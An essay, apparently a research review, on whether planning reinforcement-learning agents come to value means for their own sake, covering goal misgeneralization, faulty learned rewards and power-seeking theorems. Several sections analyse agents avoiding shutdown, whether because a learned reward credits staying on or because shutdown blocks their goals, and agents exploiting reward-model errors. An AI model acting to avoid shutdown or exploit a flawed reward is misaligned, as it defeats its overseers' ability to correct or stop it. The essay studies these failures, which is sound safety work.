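The agents need a way to discard old rewards near T1 while keeping their experience of everything else. An ordinary replay buffer deletes its oldest experience when it is full. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) introduces a buffer that, when it holds too many experiences close to a new one, deletes the oldest of those.

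To judge how close two states are, the agent first explores at random and trains a small network to give similar codes to states one action apart. PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from whole sequences of experience, so their buffer erases only the outdated reward and keeps the rest of the sequence, which the model can still use to learn how the arm moves.

With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna all adapted in phase 2. DreamerV2's predicted reward at T1 fell to about 1, and the model retained what it had learned about T2. The buffer was also much smaller. In Mountain Car it held about 30,000 experiences, compared with 4.5 million for the best ordinary buffer.

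In a small grid, Dyna agents with very large ordinary buffers also did well in phase 2 for a time. Their buffers had collected enough new examples of T1 to outweigh the old ones but still held old examples of T2. Performance fell again as the old T2 examples disappeared. An agent that scores well once shortly after a change may therefore not keep doing so.

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made their agent adapt faster by dividing up the model as well. The agent groups states by their rewards, which gives one group for T1, one for T2 and one for everything else. Each group has its own list of experiences and its own part of the reward model. When a reward looks unusual, the agent clears that group's list and retrains the matching part, while the rest of the model stays frozen. It then updates its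 critic with predictions from all the groups, so the new value of T1 can spread.

Agents with partial models adapted much faster than agents with local forgetting in all four environments. The pattern was similar when Alver and colleagues made the rewards noisy and the zone around T1 slippery. The more efficient version used about as much memory and time as an ordinary agent.

These remedies show that planners built on neural networks can revalue a means. But the tasks were small and well suited to both methods. The targets in the arm task were only about 25 actions away, and grouping states by reward is easy when only two places give a reward. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues also expect their measure of closeness would need updating if the environment's dynamics changed.

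### Tests of newer agents

More recent tests have mostly changed how the environment works, not the reward. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, trained AlphaZero agents in small mazes with two walls and then moved the gaps in the walls. The agents could search with a correct model of the new maze, but their critic and policy prior had been trained on the old one.

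When the new gaps reversed the route the agents had learned, standard AlphaZero barely improved even with a relatively large search budget. A modified search solved these mazes with a small budget. It drops the exploration bonus, keeps part of the previous search tree after each move, and forbids paths that revisit a position. Without the last change, the agents almost never reached the goal, and a tree of 512 nodes did not extend past a wall.

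The corridor example suggests why. If a search can't revisit a cell, it can't keep returning to a stale value by moving back and forth, and 17 moves are then enough to find the right direction from any cell. So decision-time planning can overcome a stale critic if the search is deep enough and avoids loops. Tamassia and Böhmer's mazes had no randomness, and repeated positions would be harder to recognize in a task with continuous states.

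In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) tested DreamerV3 on a simulated walking robot after doubling gravity or halving the strength of its motors. An agent that kept its whole replay buffer never recovered. After gravity doubled, its average return levelled off at 256, compared with 459 for an agent that deleted nearly all its old experience. Under a milder change, to 1.5 times normal gravity, the agent that kept its buffer recovered to about 900, while the other reached only about 716.

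Clearing the buffer had not helped DreamerV2 adapt in the LoCA test, probably because less of its old experience was wrong. Doubled gravity affects nearly every movement, whereas LoCA changes the reward in one place and leaves the rest of the agent's experience valid. An agent that can't tell how far a change extends has no single safe rule for which experience to forget.

Real robots also take time to adapt. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that a model car needed about 10,000 steps to adjust to one change in its dynamics, and leaves changes in reward to future work. The survey *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes newer methods, such as ARROW and DRAGO, that help world models remember earlier tasks. It concludes that none of the work it reviews has yet produced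 a single agent that keeps learning, with both this kind of memory and the ability to continually revise what has changed.

Training an agent on a new goal may not remove the old one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained on one goal and then another still valued features of the first, even when those features were irrelevant to the second.

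Some agents receive the goal as an input, so they don't have to discover through experience that it has changed. *EVOKE* (2026) tests such agents on 812 pairs of goals. The goals in each pair share the same situation and available actions but call for different actions. The initial policy chose correctly for both goals in only 19.5 per cent of pairs, and more than half of its errors were actions that suited the other goal. It had learned to respond mainly to the situation, so being told the new goal was not enough. Training on the same situations with different goals more than doubled its success rate.

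## Can a planning agent come to want options for their own sake?

An agent that gives up a means once it stops leading to reward doesn't want that means for its own sake. A planner might seem certain to behave this way. If it recalculates the value of waiting for every decision, by adding up the rewards that waiting leads to, it doesn't need to store that value, and a value it doesn't store can't persist after waiting stops being useful.

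This argument holds for an ideal planner, which follows every action to the end of the episode with a correct model and correct rewards, and takes the maximum value at each choice. When waiting no longer leads to extra reward, the planner calculates no extra value for it, however often the agent has waited before.

Real planners stop earlier and rely on what they learned in training, so some old values can survive. A small test where this can show up lets an agent either settle for a reward of 6 or give up 1 to wait and then choose between two moves that are each worth 6. Because the moves are worth the same, the choice adds nothing and waiting is worth only 5, so the agent should settle. If it waits, it has given up reward for an option that can't help it, and the fault could lie in several parts of the agent.

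### Where a planner can store the value of a means

Such a preference could most obviously arise in the critic. Suppose open choices were usually worth 10 in training, so the critic assigns a leaf value of 10 to any position with a choice in it. A one-step search then values waiting at 10 − 1 = 9, and the agent waits. A two-step search compares the moves, finds that both are worth 6, and the agent settles. As in the reward-change experiments, the stale leaf value causes a mistake only when the search stops too early. Maximization bias can have a similar effect. In both cases the agent is wrong about future reward, and it will stop giving up reward to keep the option if it searches further.

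The policy prior can keep an agent waiting even when every value in the search is correct. Suppose settling is worth more than waiting, but the prior gives waiting 99 per cent and settling 1 per cent. A MuZero search of 800 simulations then never tries settling, so the agent chooses waiting, which the search correctly values at 5. Distilling the search result into the prior strengthens the habit. A much larger search or a more even prior would correct the choice. If the agent settles as soon as its designer evens out the prior, it did not want options for their own sake.

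An error in the reward model is harder to remove. If the model adds an extra reward of 2 to every state that has an open choice, waiting appears to be worth −1 + 2 + 6 = 7. A deeper search gives the same answer, because the calculation is correct for those rewards. If the agent can wait repeatedly, a deeper search makes the error larger. Ten waits followed by a move appear to be worth 16, but their true value is −4. This is terminalization in the full sense, because the agent gives up reward to keep useless options open while correctly predicting everything that will follow.

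Whether experience corrects this error depends on where the reward comes from. MuZero's reward model learns to predict the rewards that the environment gives, so after a few more waits it would learn that waiting reduces the reward by 1. But designers sometimes learn a reward function from human judgements and then train an agent to maximize it. That agent never receives a separate, true reward that could expose the mistake.

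In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) finds values in a less obvious place, the way an agent divides up its possibilities. In one example, Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha has given up the dietary rules but still plans lunch by asking "meat or dairy?", which can lead to a different meal than asking "spicy or not?" Aronowitz argues that some of Masha's old values survive in that question about meat or dairy.

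The argument is about humans and other animals, but it could extend to artificial planners. An agent that describes situations only as "choice open" or "choice closed" can't represent that two moves yield the same reward, and searching further with those descriptions won't help.

| Where the value is | Effect of a deeper search | Effect of more experience |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf values | Corrects the choice once the search passes the leaf | Corrects it if the agent keeps waiting |
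| Policy prior | Corrects it once the search tries settling | Corrects it if the agent sometimes settles |
| Reward model | Doesn't correct it and can make it worse | Corrects it only if the agent still receives the true reward |
| Division into states | Doesn't correct it | Corrects it only if the agent learns new divisions |

### Keys and chests

The best-known experiment on an agent that overvalues a means to its reward involved no planning. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes that contain keys and chests. Opening a chest earns a reward and uses up one key, while picking up a key earns nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

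The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes using PPO, a standard model-free method that adjusts a policy with the help of a critic. In the test mazes, it routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The average return, which Langosco and colleagues plot without giving figures, was much lower in the test mazes than in training.

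Chasing the inventory is a much worse mistake than making a detour for a spare key. The discount factor was 0.999, so a 20-step detour reduces the value of a later chest by only 2 per cent, whereas an agent that chases the inventory misses every remaining chest.

The training mazes gave this agent little reason to learn anything other than collecting keys, though it looks like an agent that wants keys for their own sake. Keys were scarce in those mazes, so each one could open a chest and fetching all of them was a good policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes this point in a rebuilt version of the environment, comparing the true goal with a proxy that also rewards picking up keys. An agent that pursues the proxy in a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests collects keys a little too early but still goes on to the chests, whereas with 10 keys and 3 chests it takes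 long detours. An agent trained only on mazes with few keys and many chests therefore has almost no evidence about which goal is correct.

More varied training might have been enough to prevent the problem. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to run there, and it ignored the coin when it was placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced this failure. Langosco and colleagues did not report the same test for keys.

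The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the result carries over to more capable systems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that a language model trained on most areas of human knowledge is unlikely to hoard keys, since any current model can explain why hoarding would be a mistake. He asked GPT-4o about the strategy, and it rejected hoarding because the game rewards only opened chests. That answer is weak evidence about what an agent would do after training on mazes where hoarding always worked. In the EVOKE tests, agents often chose the action that suited another goal even though their instructions stated the right one.

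Nobody appears to have published a replication of the keys-and-chests experiment with a planning agent. It should be feasible, because the mazes are adapted from Procgen, the set of games on which Anand and colleagues trained MuZero. The nearest relevant work is on agents that propose their own targets and plan how to reach them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that such an agent can avoid some wrong goals if it learns to reject bad targets. But its method improves the agent's judgement of whether it can reach a target, so it probably wouldn't make the agent reject a spare key that is easy to reach.

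MuZero might well make the same mistake. Suppose it holds three keys, three chests remain, and opening each chest gives a reward of 1. A critic trained where chests were plentiful might value each key at 0.9, so fetching a fourth key would raise the estimated leaf value from 2.7 to 3.6. The search could correct this only by looking ahead until all three chests were open and a key was left over, which could take far more steps than a search of 50 simulations covers. The reward model would probably be accurate, since picking up a key never gave a reward in training.

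If this is right, the planning agent would collect spare keys in large mazes but not in mazes small enough to search to the end. An agent whose reward model assigned reward to keys would collect them in both.

### How little reward a means needs

Marklund and colleagues show that a small error in the reward can ruin an agent's behaviour. In their three-state example, a faulty reward of M/20 trapped the agent at the costly "instrumental goal" between the common state and the rare reward of M. With M = 100, a full round earned about 0.1 per step, so even a faulty reward just above that, about a thousandth of M, would keep the agent there forever.

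Their theorem, which Marklund and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026, concerns rewards that mix up what a state pays with what it leads to. Apart from a change of scale, the faulty reward is

r̂(s) = (1 − β) · r(s) + β · V⋆(s)

Here r is the true reward, and β (0 < β ≤ 1) is the share of the optimal value V⋆ that has leaked into the reward. V⋆ is the expected total of future rewards, measured relative to the best long-run average. By the theorem, for any β above a fixed minimum, an agent that maximizes r̂ gets the worst possible average reward, −1, if M is large enough and the agent leaves the common state rarely enough. The proof uses M > 9/β² and a chance of leaving below β/3 per step. For β = 0.1, that is a reward M above 900 and an average stay of more than 30 steps.

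The numbers are easy to check with M = 1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of leaving the common state at each step. Values in the table are relative to the common state.

| State | True reward | Optimal value | Faulty reward with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 979 | 97 |
| Terminal goal | 1,000 | 990 | 999 |

The instrumental goal is one step away from a reward of 1,000, so its optimal value is nearly as high as the terminal goal's. Adding a tenth of that value to the reward at the instrumental goal raises it from −1 to 97. Under this faulty reward, the agent earns about 10.7 per step by completing a full round and 97 per step by staying at the instrumental goal. It therefore stays, and its true reward falls from 9.8 per step to −1.

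A common way of learning rewards from people can produce the extreme case, β = 1. People choose between short stretches of behaviour, and the method treats their choices as comparisons of only the rewards within each stretch. But people also think about what will happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that the method learns the optimal value function and treats it as the reward if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, and data is unlimited. In the three-state example, the resulting agent gets stuck when M is even slightly above 1.

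Something similar happened in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent learned to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge using a reward function based on human feedback. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The reward function rewarded the agent for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues point out that the agent could return to the rung any number of times, while finishing the level would have ended the game.

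They also describe a perverse case in which people want an agent to shut down. If the learned reward function gives credit for steps towards shutdown, the agent can earn more by staying on and repeating those steps. It would then avoid shutdown because the function rewards those steps as ends in themselves.

Rewarding progress doesn't have to cause this problem. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add rewards for progress without changing which policies are best. Roughly, the agent gains credit as it approaches the goal and loses that credit when it moves away, so it gains nothing by going in circles. A learned reward function lacks this safeguard unless its designers build one in.

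### Why better planning makes the error worse

The theorem assumes that the agent maximizes the faulty reward exactly. An agent that maximizes it less well can earn more true reward, because it sometimes leaves the instrumental goal by mistake. In the example with M = 1,000, an agent that flips a coin at each step to decide whether to leave that goal earns 9.7 per step, almost as much as the best policy. An agent that leaves only once in 100 steps earns 4.5. If it leaves once in 1,000 steps, it earns nothing on average, and if it never leaves, it earns −1.

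A deeper search can cause the same failure. Suppose the agent is at the instrumental goal and its search counts only the rewards within its depth. A one-step search compares 999 for moving on with 97 for staying, so the agent moves on and collects the true reward. In a two-step search, staying for one step and then moving on appears to give 97 + 999 = 1,096, which is more than moving on at once. The agent therefore stays. At the next step it makes the same calculation and stays again, so it never moves on. With discounting, this happens whenever γ is above about 0.9.

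The two-step search correctly predicts what its actions lead to. With the true rewards, it would move on immediately, because an extra step at the instrumental goal lowers its total reward by 1. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the general point that an agent that plans with a learned model becomes more competent as it gets better at predicting what follows an action, but if its reward model has a consistent bias, it also becomes more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

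Planning can remove a stored value that conflicts with the rewards it uses, but it cannot independently check those rewards, which limits the argument from recomputation.

### What does a planner aim at?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether an agent like AlphaZero pursues reward. Steven Byrnes argues that it pursues its learned value function. AlphaZero's search rarely reaches the end of a game, so for most of the game it plans to reach positions its network rates highly.

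Byrnes expects the same of more general agents that plan. An agent considering inventing a new kind of microscope can't look up the reward for a half-formed idea, but it can get an estimate from a learned value function. Byrnes also doesn't assume that these estimates will eventually match the reward, because in a changing world with irreversible actions, an agent can't try enough things to correct them all.

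On the opposing view, the reward is the target and the network is only a shortcut for calculating it. If the search continued for long enough, every line would end in a real win, draw or loss, and the network's errors would no longer matter. Supporters of this view point out that when such programs are ahead, they give up pieces or territory to make a win more certain, even if they win by less. A program that had come to want pieces for their own sake wouldn't do that.

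Both descriptions fit AlphaZero, depending on the position. If the search is deep enough to find that a sacrifice forces checkmate, the agent acts on that result. If the checkmate is too far away, the agent relies on the network's estimate and may keep the piece. Sandmann and colleagues found this pattern in Leela, whose policy network rejected many winning sacrifices that the full engine found with enough search. The claim about an unlimited search is correct, but the searches agents use to choose moves are limited.

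MuZero also learns its reward model, so even an unlimited search would aim at predicted reward. If that model predicts reward for keeping options open, a longer search improves the agent's pursuit of predicted reward without bringing it closer to the designer's goal. That the agent's target is reward is therefore reassuring only if it plans with the right reward.

An agent's policy and critic can also have different targets. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic of their coin-collecting agent gave the highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When they made the wall permeable, the policy took the agent straight through it in all 114 cases, past the positions the critic rated highest. A planner that used this critic for its leaf values would probably have stopped at the wall, so adding search to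 a trained agent could replace one wrong goal with another.

### People who pay to keep doors open

People can plan, and they sometimes give up rewards to keep options that are no use to them. Shin and Ariely (2004) studied this with a computer game in *Keeping Doors Open*. Players had a fixed number of clicks and three doors, each leading to a room. Every click inside a room paid a small random amount, and switching to another room used up a click. For some players, each click also shrank the doors of the other two rooms, and a door disappeared for good after 15 clicks without a visit.

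In the first experiment, 157 players had 100 clicks each, and all three rooms paid an average of 3 cents per click. Players whose doors could disappear switched rooms 16.7 times and gave up 14 per cent of the most they could have earned, compared with 7.5 times and 8 per cent for the others. This doesn't yet show a mistake, because the players had to find out what the rooms paid, and an open door has option value while its room might turn out to be the best.

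The second experiment tested that explanation by letting some players practise first and telling others in advance that all the rooms had the same average. Both groups switched rooms less than players without this help, but the threat of losing a door increased switching by a similar amount with or without it. The effect remained in a third experiment, which charged players 3 cents per switch.

The fourth experiment comes closest to testing whether players want options for their own sake. In one version, players could bring back a door that had disappeared, free of charge, with a single click. Keeping the door open was worthless, since returning to the room would cost the same whether or not the door had disappeared.

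| What happened to unused doors | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| They stayed open | 6.1 |
| They disappeared for good | 12.8 |
| They disappeared, and restoring one was free | 10.4 |
| They disappeared, and restoring one cost 6 cents | 13.0 |
| They disappeared, and restoring one cost 30 cents | 12.1 |

Players who could restore doors for free still switched much more than players whose doors stayed open. Shin and Ariely conclude that the players mainly disliked seeing an option disappear and were less concerned with flexibility. The experiment had only 91 players in five groups, so the differences among the last four rows are too uncertain to interpret, but the gap between the first row and the others is clear.

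An aversion to losing options is slightly different from a desire to have them, although both make people give something up to keep useless ones. The aversion may also be a habit that works well outside the game, where lost opportunities are seldom easy to recover. The players had only a few minutes to unlearn it, so the results can't show whether it would last. They do show that being able to plan and knowing that the rooms pay the same aren't enough to remove it.

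The free-restoration version would also be a good test for artificial agents. An accurate planner should let the doors close. If an agent keeps them open, its designers could give it more search and then more experience, and see which changes its behaviour.

### Seeking options without wanting them

An agent can also pursue options reliably when it values them only as a means. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to prove how common this is. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

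power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E( V⋆(s) − R(s) )

E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts the reward of the current state because the agent can no longer influence it, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can move freely between two states and stay in either will go to the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. The difference has the same form as option value, except that the average is over goals the agent might have had.

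The main proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose an agent can go left or right and can't come back, and the right side contains a copy of everything on the left plus something more. If a reward function makes left the best choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces another that makes right the best choice. Each reward function that favors left therefore has its own counterpart that favors right, so at least as many favor right as left. By a related argument, an agent that maximizes its average reward avoids shutdown under most arrangements of the rewards, because shutdown is only one of the places it could end up.

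In Turner and colleagues' example, this guarantees at least half of the arrangements. Turner and Tadepalli raised the figure to three quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). The example has four states in which an agent can stay forever, including shutdown. They suggest that in Pac-Man, which has vastly more such states, dying immediately would be best under perhaps one reward function in a million.

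Each of these agents has its own goal and avoids shutdown because it can reach higher rewards elsewhere. None of them wants options or survival for their own sake, and any of them would shut down at once if that gave the highest reward.

The theorems assume a finite, fully observable environment and an optimal policy. Trained agents usually meet neither condition, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, and Turner has since called optimal policies a misleading way to think about the safety of trained systems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* drops the optimality requirement. It shows that a tendency to seek power requires only a retargetable decision procedure, which is roughly one whose behavior can be redirected by changing its goal. Krakovna and Kramar extend the results to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*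 (2023), but they assume a training algorithm whose policy is optimal on the training data.

Thorstad's more basic objection is that we can't learn much about which reward function an agent will have by counting reward functions. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two numbers were swapped, but that doesn't mean this person could easily have turned out that way. Training also selects goals, and it may not make every arrangement of rewards equally likely.

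The count also depends on how the designer describes the environment. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A sensible agent might regard all of Dreamland's states as much the same and treat them like shutdown, but then the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

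An agent that also cares about other things may pass up a useful option if getting it would mean sacrificing them. Thorstad would find money helpful for many purposes but still wouldn't rob a bank. The theorems therefore give a reason to expect capable agents with many kinds of goal to seek options, but they don't establish how much harm an agent would accept to keep its options.

Better planning brings an agent closer to the optimal policies that the theorems describe. In the original settle-or-wait example, the two-step search chose to wait when the coin-flipper's critic did not. With an up-to-date reward model, it also stopped waiting as soon as the payoff fell. A good planner may therefore be less likely to want options for their own sake but better at getting them.

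The two motives also need different remedies. If an agent avoids shutdown because its reward function credits it for staying on, correcting the reward removes the motive. But an agent with an accurate reward for fetching coffee also has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't deliver the coffee once it is off. Its reward has no error to correct, and a better search would only make it more likely to predict a shutdown in time to avoid it.
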